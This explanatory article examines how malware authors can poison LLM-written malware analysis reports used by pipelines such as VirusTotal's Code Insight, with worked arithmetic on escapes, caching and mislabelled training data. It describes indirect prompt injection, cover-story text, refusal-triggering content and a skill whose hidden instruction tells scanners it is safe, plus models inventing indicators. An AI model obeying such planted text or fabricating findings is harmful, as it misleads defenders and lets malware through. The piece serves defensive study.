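# Poisoning of malware detection pipelines through analysis reports written by language models

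## How a language model's report enters malware detection

Malware is software that steals data, damages systems or gives an outsider control of someone else's machine. Malware detection means identifying such files, preferably before anyone runs them. Security companies have used large language models for this since 2023. A model reads material from a suspicious file and writes an analysis report describing what the file appears to do, usually with a verdict (benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious) and often with a confidence score. Security teams use these reports to rank alerts, software registries use them to approve packages, and other AI systems use them as background.

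Most of these users never analyse the file themselves, so an error in the report can spread widely. Report poisoning means causing a false, misleading or missing report that later systems rely on. The term is broader than the older "data poisoning", which means corrupting the examples a machine learning model learns from. A poisoned report may end up among such examples, but it can also cause harm within seconds by leading a registry to let a malicious package through.

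### Signatures, sandboxes and trained classifiers

A signature is a pattern that identifies malware someone has already seen, such as a sequence of bytes or a combination of strings. Antivirus software compares each new file with a large collection of signatures. The comparison is fast, but it works only after someone has found the malware and written a signature for it. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) gives an example from VirusTotal, a Google service that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines. No engine flagged one Mac program on the day it arrived, but eleven flagged it ten days later.

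A sandbox is an isolated machine that runs the file and records which processes start, which files change, and which servers the program contacts. The order of these events also matters. PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, often runs on healthy machines, but VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when a Windows component for HTML applications has started it. Sandboxes record only the behaviour that their environment triggers, as Choi's *MARS* (2026) points out. Choi's sandbox watches each file for 60 seconds, so a program that waits two minutes before acting would look idle.

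Classifiers learn from large numbers of labelled files. Software turns each file into numerical features (sizes, counts, the presence or absence of certain functions), and the classifier learns which combinations are associated with malware. It can recognise a file nobody has seen before if the file resembles the training examples. The classifier outputs a score with little explanation.

Language models add an explanation in ordinary prose. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024), Vicente Diaz of Google considered this especially helpful in "gray cases", such as an installer that may be harmless in itself but could easily deliver malware. VirusTotal (2025) describes a case in which its model gave a harmless explanation for suspicious features. The file was a Flash game that contained scrambled code and encryption functions, both common in malware. According to the model's report, games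 often use such techniques to enforce copy protection or prevent tampering. This kind of explanation saves an analyst time, but an attacker would also want one attached to a malicious file.

Language models are also adopted because some malicious files now contain no code, and detecting them requires reading their instructions for meaning. AI coding agents follow plain-text instruction and settings files, and a harmful file can have valid syntax. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) reports that signature-based scanners frequently find nothing in such files. In October 2026, VirusTotal counted 6,637 malicious "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents) among the 35,878 it had analysed, and 62% of the malicious ones held no malicious code, only instructions in plain language.

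### One file, from upload to decision

Suppose an employee downloads an installer that no antivirus engine recognises. The company's security system picks it up for triage, the first sorting that decides which files get a closer look and how soon.

The file goes first to the evidence builder. This is ordinary software, with no language model in it, that pulls selected features out of the file and puts them into a form that a model can read. Choi lists what such a bundle holds for Windows and Linux programs:

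- the file's structure, including its headers, sections and any digital signature;
- its imports, meaning the functions that it borrows from the operating system or from shared libraries;
- readable strings, such as web addresses, file paths and commands;
- matches with detection rules, and signs that someone has packed the program (compressed or encrypted it so that its contents appear only when it runs);
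- optionally, decompiled code and a record of behaviour in a sandbox;
- a note of which collection steps worked and which failed.

The bundle then goes to the model together with the operator's instructions. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which the model gets one query per file and returns a verdict, a confidence value between 0 and 1, and a short account of its reasoning. *Trident* (2026) gives the model a sandbox record instead of the file's static features and asks for a true-or-false verdict with a detailed explanation. According to *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (VirusTotal, 2026), a service that VirusTotal added in June 2026 to check code-editor extensions returns a verdict, a separate risk level and descriptions of the risks it found.

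It is easy to read too much into the report's confidence value and explanation. Although the confidence value looks like a probability, the model writes it the same way it writes the prose, and nobody has necessarily checked that nine in ten files scored 0.9 are malware. The explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Choi notes that a plausible rationale does not establish that the decision rested on it.

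Finally, the pipeline acts on the report. For the installer, a rule might delete the file if the verdict is malicious, release it if the verdict is benign, and send it to an analyst's queue if the verdict is suspicious. By this step, the pipeline has usually stopped examining the file itself.

### How Code Insight prepares a file

VirusTotal's Code Insight is the best-documented system of this kind in large-scale use. It began in April 2023 with PowerShell scripts under 25 kilobytes, which a model could read whole. As Google's Gemini models came to accept longer inputs, VirusTotal added office documents with macros, PDFs, browser extensions and software packages. It added compiled programs last, which needed a different approach.

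Disassemblers and decompilers can turn a compiled program's machine instructions back into readable text, but the text is very long. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) reports that malware binaries often contain hundreds or thousands of functions, far more than fits into a model's input. Quintero and colleagues found that the full decompiled text of Apple programs often exceeded even the largest model input limits, and that processing it would have been too slow and expensive anyway.

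Code Insight sends the model a distilled version of the program. For an Apple binary, this version contains the entry points (where execution begins), the important imports and exports, the relevant strings, and summaries of selected functions. The summaries come from Binary Ninja, a commercial analysis tool that translates machine code into a more compact intermediate language. The distilled version fits into Gemini's input window of one million tokens (words or parts of words), so one call to the model produces the report, whatever the size of the original program. Quintero and colleagues write that the aim is a fast first pass and that the distilled version does not reconstruct the program's full logic.

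Volume is the reason for making only one call per file. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day, or about 23 a second, and wants Code Insight eventually to process every one as it arrives. When Google Cloud tested an earlier pipeline on 1,000 Windows files, the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, took an average of 12.72 seconds per file, not counting unpacking and decompilation. At that speed, VirusTotal would have almost 300 model calls running at any moment with one call per file, and almost 3,000 with ten. Newer models will have changed these figures, but ten calls per file would still mean ten times as many running at once. Human analysts are no alternative at this scale, since even large operations had manually examined fewer than 1% of new files in comparable depth.

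Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that takes the opposite approach. Its model repeatedly calls decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, examines functions one by one and adds each result to a "chain of evidence" that a reviewer can follow. It can also run a validator, which compares claims in the draft report with that chain. This takes far more work per file. Microsoft tried the system on nearly 4,000 difficult files awaiting expert review, a small fraction of the number VirusTotal receives in an hour.

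Code Insight's model does not receive the antivirus engines' results. VirusTotal (2023) presented this as a strength, and it does help catch errors, because the model cannot simply copy those results. But it also matters for poisoning, because whoever made the file supplies everything in the model's input except VirusTotal's own instructions. The model in the Apple pipeline likewise worked from the binary alone, with no outside metadata.

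### Who acts on the report

A downstream consumer is any system or person that acts on the report without reanalysing the file. Some consumers use only the verdict, while others use the prose or the indicators. Indicators are traces, such as domains, network addresses and file hashes, that let defenders recognise the same malware elsewhere.

| Downstream consumer | What it takes from the report | What it does with it |
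|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The verdict | Publishes, marks or rejects a package |
| Alert queue | The verdict and sometimes the score | Sets the order in which analysts open alerts |
| Case store | All of it | Keeps it for searches and comparison with later files |
| Blocklist | Indicators | Stops matching files and network traffic |
| Training set | The verdict, as a label | Supplies examples to a classifier |
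| Another model | The prose, often with the verdict | Uses it as background for its own answer or action |
| Human reader | The prose, verdict and indicators | Investigates, isolates a machine or closes the case |

Approval gates are the simplest systems that use a language model's report. According to the security company Penligent, a benign verdict can lead to automatic approval on ClawHub, a registry of skills for AI agents. Detection systems linked verdicts to fixed actions before language models existed. The documentation for OPSWAT's file-scanning software pairs a malicious verdict with blocking and an unknown verdict with further analysis.

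Security teams often sort alerts by severity, so a file downgraded from malicious to suspicious may wait longer for an analyst, as Choi and colleagues observe. This delay gives the attacker more time, even if the file is never classified as benign.

Case stores keep reports for a long time. VirusTotal holds records on more than two billion files. According to VirusTotal's *Information about files*, each record has a separate field for the model's text, alongside the antivirus results, the sandbox verdicts and an overall threat verdict. Customers can search that text. At the launch of Code Insight, VirusTotal demonstrated a search for "keylogger", which returned files whose reports described keystroke recording. A keylogger whose report didn't mention keystroke recording would not appear in such a search, no matter how many antivirus engines had flagged the file.

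The records a store keeps also limit what later users can do with them. Choi tested how well a malware sample's family could be identified from different records of the same analysis. The original evidence text worked best, followed by a list of the model's claims about the file, and then the bare verdict. A consumer that receives only a label therefore has little evidence for checking whether it is wrong.

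Indicators can reach a blocklist through a person or through software. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes an analyst who submits a scrambled script, receives the address of the server that controls the malware, blocks that address across the company and isolates the affected machine. Google's platform can also extract indicators itself when a user submits a published article about a threat. It summarises the article with Gemini, pulls out every file, domain and address, and links them to objects already in the database (Google Threat Intelligence, 2025).

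Training sets keep the verdict from a report and little else, so a label from a language model looks the same as one from a human expert unless somebody records its source. *Trident* includes a similar arrangement, in which a language model reads the sandbox record of a malware sample and writes detection rules that ordinary software can run on other files.

Other models have started using these reports more recently, and in a growing number of ways. VirusTotal (2026) describes an experimental plugin that inserts recent verdicts and fragments of Code Insight text into an AI agent's input before the agent's model runs, and a companion plugin that can quarantine files and block programs. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra put Code Insight's description of a code-editor extension into the prompt of a threat-intelligence agent, which then linked the extension to an act of software sabotage from 2022.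 A report can also become part of the input for the next report on the same file. VirusTotal's *Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows* (2025) introduced a tool for examining programs function by function, in which every request to the model includes the summaries that the analyst has accepted so far. The analyst can correct a summary before accepting it, but any mistake left uncorrected is included in later requests.

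### Three forms of report poisoning

The most obvious form is a false verdict. Usually this means malware gets a benign verdict, or a weaker one than it deserves, but an attacker might also want a malicious verdict on somebody else's harmless package. The verdict can be wrong even when the report describes the code accurately. Quintero and colleagues report a case, with no attacker involved, in which Code Insight accurately described how a component of a programming tool communicated but classed it as malicious. A reader who knew the tool could have corrected the mistake from the description, but an approval gate that used only the verdict could not have.

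Misleading details are harder to notice than a wrong verdict, because people check the verdict and find it correct. Diaz's talk, as SC Media reported it, included the example of a malware sample with a function for creating "puppies". Code Insight still flagged the file as malicious, but its report added that puppies are wonderful creatures. The remark was harmless, but the sample's author had managed to get it into a security report. A wrong server address could put an innocent company on a blocklist, and a wrong attribution could lead investigators to the wrong group. A report can also mislead by giving a correct verdict an unduly low confidence score.

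Models also produce misleading detail without help from attackers, which makes this form of poisoning hard to recognise afterwards. *LCC-LLM* (2026), a paper on attributing malware to its makers, lists unsupported indicators and invented threat claims among the faults of current model-written analysis. Microsoft found a mild case when Project Ire analysed a program that shuts down antivirus software. The system correctly judged the program malicious but misidentified one function as a defence against debugging. The validator flagged that claim as unsupported.

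In the remaining form, the model produces no usable report because it refuses the task, stops partway or never finishes. Attackers have an interest in this too. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that contains text on subjects AI models decline to handle. Whether a missing report does any harm depends on how the consumer interprets it. VirusTotal's *Analyses* lists separate result categories for an antivirus engine that times out, one that fails and one that reports the file as harmless. A consumer that checks only for malicious results will treat all three the same.

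A system fails open when it lets a file through because a check did not happen. The experimental plugin that passes verdicts to an AI agent fails open by default, so the agent keeps working if VirusTotal is unreachable. Most users would probably choose this default, since otherwise the agent would stop whenever a remote service did. But the default gives an attacker a reason to make analysis fail.

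### Why the file can influence its own report

A language model interprets the meaning of sentences inside a file, which an antivirus engine that compares bytes does not, so an attacker can use those sentences to influence the analysis. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material to be analysed as one stream of text, and no mechanism reliably keeps it from treating part of the material as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this to change what the model does. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a program, and needs no access to the model or to the operator's instructions.

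Operators can label text from the file as untrusted data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it, as Choi's prompts do for strings, commands and decompiled code. This is sensible, but the label is also text that the model has to interpret along with everything else. Hostile text can also mislead the model without giving it instructions. A cover-story attack supplies a false but plausible account of why an innocent program would have the file's suspicious features, and leaves the model to conclude that the file is harmless.

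Malware analysis systems exist to examine hostile files, whereas an assistant that summarises email encounters hostile messages only as exceptions. The author of a malicious program chooses its strings, its function names and much of its metadata, and can change many of them without affecting what the program does. Malware authors can also fake a file's creation date, according to VirusTotal's documentation. Because the evidence builder's job is to extract the file's text, it can pass the adversary's words to the model even when it works flawlessly. The system has not yet determined which files are malicious, so it has to treat the text in all of them as possibly hostile.

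Some malware authors already write text for the language models that analyze their files. One of the malicious skills that VirusTotal described in October 2026 posed as a security tool and hid an instruction to the user's AI agent in invisible characters. Its last line was a visible message to automated scanners, saying that the file had passed an audit and was safe.

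## What follows from the design: how one false report changes later decisions

Some of the damage from a false report depends only on how the pipeline combines its parts, so simple arithmetic can describe it before any experiment. The formulas below apply to malicious files whose makers have tried to influence the report.

### The chance that a malicious file escapes

Let *p* be the chance that such a file gets a benign report. Suppose the pipeline also has a second detector, such as an antivirus engine or a sandbox, that catches the file with probability *d*.

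If the pipeline relies only on the report, the share of attacked files that escapes is *p*, the share whose reports wrongly call them benign. If a second detector can also block files, a file escapes only when its report is benign and the second detector misses it. When the two errors are independent, so that a false report doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second detector, the share that escapes is *p*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of attacked files the second detector catches. With *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.8, the second detector cuts escapes from 40% to 8%.

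Independence is a strong assumption. The formula that holds without it is *p*(1 − *d′*), where *d′* is the second detector's catch rate on the files that received a false report. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the same quantity as the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the two errors occur together. That paper is about AI systems that write and test software, but its formula also applies here. The observed escape rate divided by the product of the miss rates is 1 when the errors are independent and higher when the detectors tend to fail on the same files.

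If the second detector works only from the file, its overall catch rate still limits how many attacked files escape. A detector that misses 20% of attacked files cannot let more than 20% through, even if the first check misses all the same files. That limit disappears if the detector reads the report first, because *d* was its catch rate without the report. A second language model that always agreed with the report would have a *d′* of zero. Escapes would return to 40%, although the pipeline would still appear to have two checks.

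A pipeline that fails open also releases files that have no usable report. If an attack prevents a usable report with probability *m*, the release rate of a report-only gate rises from *p* to *p* + *m*. Adding more models may not help. In Choi's tests, 11 malicious files produced errors with all six models because the shared evidence builder did not limit the total size of its output, which reached 25.2 megabytes for one file. No attack caused these errors, but a gate that failed open would have released all 11 files whichever model it used.

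### A worked day with 10,000 files

The numbers in this example are invented. A company receives 10,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious. The language model writes a benign report for 10 of the 100 if none carry an attack, and for 40 if they all do. The second detector catches 80 of the 100 in both cases. The model wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 clean files, and the detector wrongly flags 1%. On its own, the detector would release 20 malicious files and stop 99 clean ones.

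| Rule | Malicious files released, no attack | Malicious files released, all attacked | Clean files stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone decides | 10 | 40 | 198 |
| Either can block, and they work separately | 2 | 8 | 295 |
| Either can block, but the detector reads the report and then catches only 30% of the falsely cleared files | 7 | 28 | 198 to 295 |
| The model reviews the detector's alarms, and a benign report cancels them | 28 | 52 | 2 |

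Under the last rule, the detector misses 20 malicious files as before, and false reports cancel 32 of its 80 correct alarms, so 52 files escape. The company would do better with either tool alone. Someone might still choose this rule because it cuts the clean files stopped each day from 99 to 2 and, on days without an attack, lets through only eight more malicious files than the detector alone. Letting the report also block files the detector passed would reduce escapes to 40, but the detector's verdict would then no longer affect any decision.

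Real models show a similar trade-off without any attacker. In *TRIAGE-CPG*, Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) had eight language models sort 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and then calculated what would happen if a second model re-examined the files that the first had marked suspicious. In the best-scoring pair, the second model would have shortened the list from 44 files to 35 but cleared two malicious ones. In another pair, it would have shortened the list from 103 files to 25 but cleared 22 malicious ones.

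### Why detectors miss the same files

Two detectors that never interact can still miss the same files, because some files are harder than others. Suppose half of the malicious files are plain and half are packed, and each detector misses 10% of the plain ones and 50% of the packed ones. Each then misses 30% overall, so if their errors were independent across all files, both would miss 9%. Both in fact miss 13%, even if their errors are independent within each group. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* derives this result for redundant systems in general, and shows that deliberately different designs can fail together less often than independent ones would. If one detector missed 50% of packed files and 10% of plain ones, and the other did the reverse, both would miss only 5%.

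Packing is a realistic example. In the test by Sava and colleagues, 29% of the malware was inside packers, protectors or installers. Averaged over the eight models, these files made up 44% of the malware that the models labeled benign and 61% of the malware they labeled suspicious. The pipeline did not unpack files, so every model faced the same obstacle.

Detectors may also share parts. According to *MalDICT* (2023), 11 antivirus products in its data used BitDefender's engine to some degree. In AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), Avira, F-Secure and TotalAV wrongly flagged the same 45 clean packages under the same detection names. A company that counted the three products separately would give one verdict triple weight.

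Language models from different companies also make overlapping errors, at least on tasks other than malware analysis. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

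Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups of models can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often every member is wrong. When any one of several models can block a file, the escape rate is the rate at which all of them miss malware. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.1% predicted from their pairwise correlations.

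A single attack can also affect two detectors through different mechanisms. When Choi and colleagues added a cover story to malicious Windows programs, Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of the 39 it had previously detected. The additions changed file features that Defender's signatures and other rules rely on. An operator who measured *d* on ordinary malware would therefore overestimate it for attacked files, even if the detector never reads prose.

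Checks that come after the report can also be influenced by it. Choi warns that a second pass by the same family of models over overlapping material may repeat the errors of the first. Ghanem argues that a human reviewer who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer provides an independent check.

### One verdict reused at every lookup

Analysing a file takes time and money, so pipelines often save the verdict under the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. According to OpenClaw, the project behind the ClawHub registry, ClawHub computes a hash for each new skill and looks it up at VirusTotal. If a Code Insight verdict already exists, ClawHub receives it immediately, without a new analysis.

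Caching lets one successful attack affect many later lookups. Suppose 200 systems look up a falsely cleared file each day, and each day there is a 10% chance that someone corrects the verdict. The false verdict then lasts ten days on average and is returned for about 2,000 lookups. In general, the expected number of affected lookups is the number of daily lookups divided by the daily chance of correction.

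OpenClaw also re-scans every active skill daily. A re-scan can correct a false verdict only if it brings new evidence or a new analysis, because looking up the same hash again could return the same report. Even a new analysis may repeat the mistake. When Sava and colleagues ran one model three times on the same 200 programs, the verdicts matched 91% of the time.

Caching keeps the good verdict on an accepted file but doesn't stop an attacker from resubmitting a rejected one, because almost any change to a file gives it a new hash and makes it appear new. If an attack works only 5% of the time and 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Attempts with similar files would probably succeed or fail together more often than independent ones, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who learns from each rejection could raise it again.

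Corrections may also fail to reach everyone who saved the old label. *Maat* (2020) describes how VirusTotal's results for Android apps change as scanners revise their verdicts. Anyone who copied a benign label before such a revision still has it unless they check again.

### A longer wait for an analyst

A downgrade from malicious to suspicious causes a long delay only when there are more alerts than analysts can open.

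Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-scoring model in Sava and colleagues' test, called 65% of the malware malicious and another 12% suspicious. It called 4% of the clean files malicious and a little over 2% suspicious. At the company in the example, with 100 malicious files among 10,000, these rates would produce 461 malicious verdicts a day, 65 of them correct, and 243 suspicious verdicts, 12 of them for malware. Malware would make up about 5% of the files called suspicious, compared with 84% in the test, where half the files were malicious.

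If the analysts can open 500 files a day, they finish the malicious list and reach 39 files on the suspicious one, leaving about 204 unread each day. After ten days the backlog holds roughly 2,040 files, and a new arrival would wait more than seven weeks if analysts took the oldest first. They would probably stop trying to read the whole list. An attacker who only got a file downgraded from malicious to suspicious would then gain nearly as much as one who got a benign verdict.

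If the same team could handle 704 files a day, it would clear both lists, and the downgrade would cause a delay of hours at most. The delay therefore depends on staffing as much as on the model.

### Wrong labels that survive retraining

If a pipeline saves verdicts as training labels, a false report can influence a classifier long after the file itself has gone. Let *W*(*t*) be the number of malicious files labelled benign in the training set before retraining round *t*. A simple recurrence is:

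*W*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *c* + *g*) × *W*(*t*) + *n*

Here *n* is the number of wrong labels that false reports add in each round, and *c* is the share of existing wrong labels that reviewers correct. The feedback term, *g*, is the number of additional wrong labels that the retrained classifier produces for each one already in the set. If the classifier's verdicts never become labels, *g* is zero.

If false reports add 40 wrong labels per round and reviewers correct 10% of all wrong labels each round, the total levels off at 400 without feedback. With *g* at 5%, it levels off at 800. With *g* at 10%, it keeps growing, because feedback adds as many wrong labels as reviewers remove. Once the false reports stop, the number of wrong labels halves in about seven rounds without feedback and in about 14 with *g* at 5%.

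This kind of feedback is a normal part of some designs. In self-training, an earlier model labels new files and a later model trains on those labels. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) describes self-training as a way to keep up with new malware without manual labelling. *ADAPT* (2025) uses the term "self-poisoning" for the way such a process can reinforce its own mistakes. Filtering labels by confidence gives incomplete protection because a classifier can be highly confident and wrong, as *MORPH* (Alam et al., 2024) points out.

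The recurrence assumes that *c*, *g* and *n* stay constant, that reviewers are equally likely to find any wrong label, and that each wrong label causes the same amount of feedback. The assumption about reviewers is probably too optimistic, because a convincing false report gives them no reason to look again. The recurrence also counts wrong labels, which do not translate directly into missed malware. Alam et al. note that neural networks often tolerate some label noise, but an attacker's errors may be less scattered than ordinary noise. In a training set of a million files, 400 wrong labels are only 0.04%, but if they all belong to a malware family with 500 examples, the classifier would be trained to treat 80% of that family as harmless.

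### Innocent files and domains reported as malicious

Blocking a file when either detector flags it lets the fewest malicious files escape, but this rule is also the easiest to use against an innocent file. An attacker who wants a competitor's package removed has to mislead only one detector. In the worked example, the rule blocks 295 clean files a day even without such an attack.

The attacker usually cannot edit the competitor's package, but can mention the competitor's domain in their own malicious file so that the report lists it among the indicators. Suppose software copies indicators from 100 reports a day to a blocklist, each report lists five domains, and 2% of those domains are legitimate. The blocklist then gains ten legitimate domains a day. If entries expire after 30 days and nobody removes them earlier, about 300 legitimate domains are on it at any time. The harm from blocking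 them depends on how many people need them, not on how dangerous the original malware was.

False detections spread between antivirus companies before language models wrote reports. *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist, describes an experiment in which the company created 20 clean files, added a false detection for ten of them and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies detected the ten files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged. Kaspersky attributed some of these detections to aggressive general-purpose rules but thought copying had clearly influenced others. Kaspersky (2015) later said it was among several companies that suffered false detections in 2012 after an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal.

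Copying makes an error look like a confirmed finding. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises a study that re-scanned 14,000 malware samples daily for more than a year and concluded that copying labels was widespread in the industry. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, reports that some vendors defend a false alarm by noting that other vendors flag the file too. A model-written report could start the same cycle if one system published its claim and a second repeated it, because the repetition would then seem to support the first system's finding. Requiring two sources before blocking a file would not help if the second had copied the first.

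False alarms are usually easier to notice than missed malware, because people complain when a program or website stops working. Sava and colleagues point out that during triage, an analyst can still correct the verdict on a clean file sent for further review, whereas malware cleared as benign leaves the queue. This advantage is smaller when software automatically deletes the file or blocks the domain, because the damage then comes before an analyst reviews the verdict.

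### What the arithmetic leaves out

The worked example assumed that every malicious file carried an attack. If only one in ten did, the report-only rule would release 13 malicious files a day, compared with 10 without attacks. An operator watching the overall detection rate could easily miss the difference, even though files carrying the attack would escape four times as often. The formulas don't predict how often attackers will try, but attackers have more reason to try when the rule works badly against them.

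The formulas also treat *p* as fixed, but it depends on the model, the type of file and the attack, and attackers can choose the combination that suits them. Some escapes do more harm than others. One program that steals a company's customer records may matter more than 50 that show unwanted advertisements.

*d′* is the hardest number to obtain because it can't be calculated from the separate catch rates of the language model and the second detector. Measuring it requires running the same attacked files through both and recording the results for each file. Joint failures may also be so rare that the test needs many files. Chen's 5.2%, for example, came from 17 of 330 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

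## Trials without an attacker: how reliable the reports are

Language models misjudge files even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and their mistakes pass to everything downstream that uses their reports. The worked example assumed that, without an attacker, the model would clear 10 of 100 malicious files. In published trials, models missed between less than 1% and about 74% of malware, depending on the model, the files and how the testers decided which files were malicious.

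Recall is the share of malicious files that a system flags. Precision is the share of its flagged files that are malicious, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean files that it flags. Calculating any of these requires a reliable list of which files are malicious, and no such list exists for files that have just appeared.

### One day of new Apple programs

On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Apple programs for the first time and ran them all through Code Insight. The model worked from a distilled version of each program, without any antivirus results, and classified 164 as malicious. That day, 67 programs were flagged by at least one of the roughly 70 antivirus engines.

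Quintero and colleagues looked mainly at the disagreements. Code Insight had passed 33 of the 67 files that the engines flagged, and manual review supported its verdict each time. Thirty were false alarms from Microsoft's engine, and Microsoft confirmed the problem and corrected its signatures on 31 October. ClamAV, an open-source engine, had flagged the other three because an unofficial app market had signed them. The label was correct under ClamAV's policy, but the programs showed no inherently malicious behaviour.

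Quintero and colleagues count "nearly 100" programs that Code Insight flagged and every engine missed. That is close to 97, the difference between the 164 programs Code Insight flagged and the 67 the engines flagged, but the subtraction works only if Code Insight also flagged all 67. It did not flag 33 of them, so the two agreed on at most 34, and Code Insight alone flagged at least 130.

Many of these extra detections were programs such as advertising software, generators of pirated licence keys, cheats for the game Roblox and e-learning tools with excessive privileges, which are not malware in the strict sense. A company might reasonably want to block all of them, but an automatic rule that treats every malicious verdict alike would handle a game cheat like a password stealer.

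Manual reverse engineering did confirm several pieces of malware that no engine had detected. One was the Mac program that eleven engines flagged ten days later. It downloaded a script from a remote server, ran it and sent local data back. The manual analysis confirmed every detail of Code Insight's account. Another promised to unlock paid features of Adobe Lightroom on jailbroken iPhones. Code Insight's published summary mentioned a custom overlay and listed piracy, credential theft and phishing as likely purposes. An expert confirmed that the overlay was a fake login window for stealing Adobe passwords. No engine flagged the file even 16 days later.

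At least one of the 164 verdicts was wrong. Code Insight accurately described a component of Hopper, a commercial decompiler, but classed it as malicious because it misidentified the component's persistent connection as a link to an attacker's server.

VirusTotal did not publish a verified label for each file, so precision and recall can't be calculated from the test. Quintero and colleagues write that the vast majority of Code Insight's findings were technically sound, but they don't say how many they checked. They also give no account of the roughly 9,800 programs that neither Code Insight nor the engines flagged. If 1% of those were malicious, both would have missed about 98 pieces of malware.

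### Mistakes that survived five checks

*Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), from the German security company G DATA, describes a much smaller trial in which the person judging the reports already knew the answers. The author, a G DATA analyst with 11 years of experience, set up two virtual machines on an old laptop. One hosted the AI agents and ran Remnux, a Linux system with tools for examining malware. The other ran Windows without an internet connection, so the agents could safely run samples on it. The first models were GPT 5.1, GPT 5.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

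The first sample was an office document that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's equation editor. GPT 5.1-mini judged it clean because it contained no macros, but reported a web domain as very suspicious. The domain belonged to the makers of oletools, the software the model had used to open the document. Oletools prints its own web address in its output, and the model mistook the address for part of the file. GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake. Adding the domain to a blocklist would have cut analysts off from the website of a tool they use.

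The larger models did better, though they needed hints. GPT 5.1 found the exploit only after the analyst told it to look for one. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the exploit by itself and gave the correct verdict, but failed to find the address from which the document would download its next stage. It searched the extracted files for text that looked like a web address, but found none because the malicious code assembles the address as it runs. Once the analyst suggested emulating the code, Sonnet found the address immediately. The analyst knew to suggest this from having solved the sample before, and an automatic pipeline has nobody to give such hints.

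For the rest of the trial, the analyst used Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus on samples the analyst had already written reports on. Each model-written report had to list the steps a person would need to verify it. The models also made separate passes over the sample to recheck addresses, hashes, file paths, registry keys and similar details. Even after five such passes, G DATA found frequent mistakes in the indicators, the relationships between files and the places where malware installs itself to survive a restart.

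The reports' verdicts were worse than their details. The models often misjudged how much a finding mattered, and when they could see VirusTotal results, they mostly followed the antivirus engines. Telling them to ignore those results only partly helped. A pipeline that treated such a report and the engines as separate checks would mostly be counting the same evidence twice. G DATA's analysts mainly receive files on which automated detection has already failed, so the engines are an especially poor guide for them.

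The article doesn't give the number of samples or errors, so we can't convert "frequent" into a rate. The author had disliked the idea of using language models for this work, but also reports successes. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet each wrote a working decryption script in 30 minutes for a sample that had taken about six hours by hand. In another case, the model searched an application of ten thousand files and found a leftover project name that the analyst had missed a year earlier.

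The analyst trusted the scripts more than the reports because a script can be run. If a script is supposed to unpack a hidden program, it either produces that program or fails, and the model can use the failure to correct itself. A successful run also confirms where the file stores the hidden program, how the encryption works and how the two stages are related. The analyst still has to check that the output is genuine, since a script could, for example, print an invented server address instead of extracting the real one. Prose can't be tested by running it, and Microsoft makes a similar point about verdicts, writing that malware classification "lacks a computable validator" because many suspicious features also occur in legitimate software.

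### Which statements in a report are least reliable

Models describe what code does more reliably than they explain what it is for. *AsmRAG* (2026), which presents a detector that compares a file's machine code with similar known code, includes an audit of 2,148 claims from model-written explanations. The evidence fully supported 97% of the claims about mechanical details, such as constants and loops, but only 82% of the claims about behaviour, such as the code's role in an attack. A second audit compared explanations with the programs' source code and found 11 invented references among 527. Most gave a specific name to a generic algorithm.

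Sava and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the malware reports that accompanied their eight models' verdicts with VirusTotal's threat intelligence on the same files. Depending on the model, the reports agreed with VirusTotal on the malware's capabilities in 75% to 96% of cases, on its type in 56% to 76%, and on its family in only 1% to 6%. Agreement on family was low partly because family names depend on vendors' conventions and on knowledge of attack campaigns, neither of which is in the code. The comparison is uncertain because the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the eight models tested.

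The reports on malware left things out more often than they exaggerated. Sava and colleagues found understatement in 45% to 56% of them and overstatement in 13% to 22%. In a case store, such omissions keep files out of search results. For clean files, an average of 35% of reports overstated the danger.

Invented indicators are less common, but the rate varies widely between models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested five models on extracting indicators from scrambled and encrypted code. Two invented none, two invented less than 0.25%, and Gemini invented 4.8%. Models that could not decode an address tended to supply a private one, from the ranges reserved for internal networks. These addresses look plausible in a report, but software that blocks one could disrupt a legitimate machine on the company's own network.

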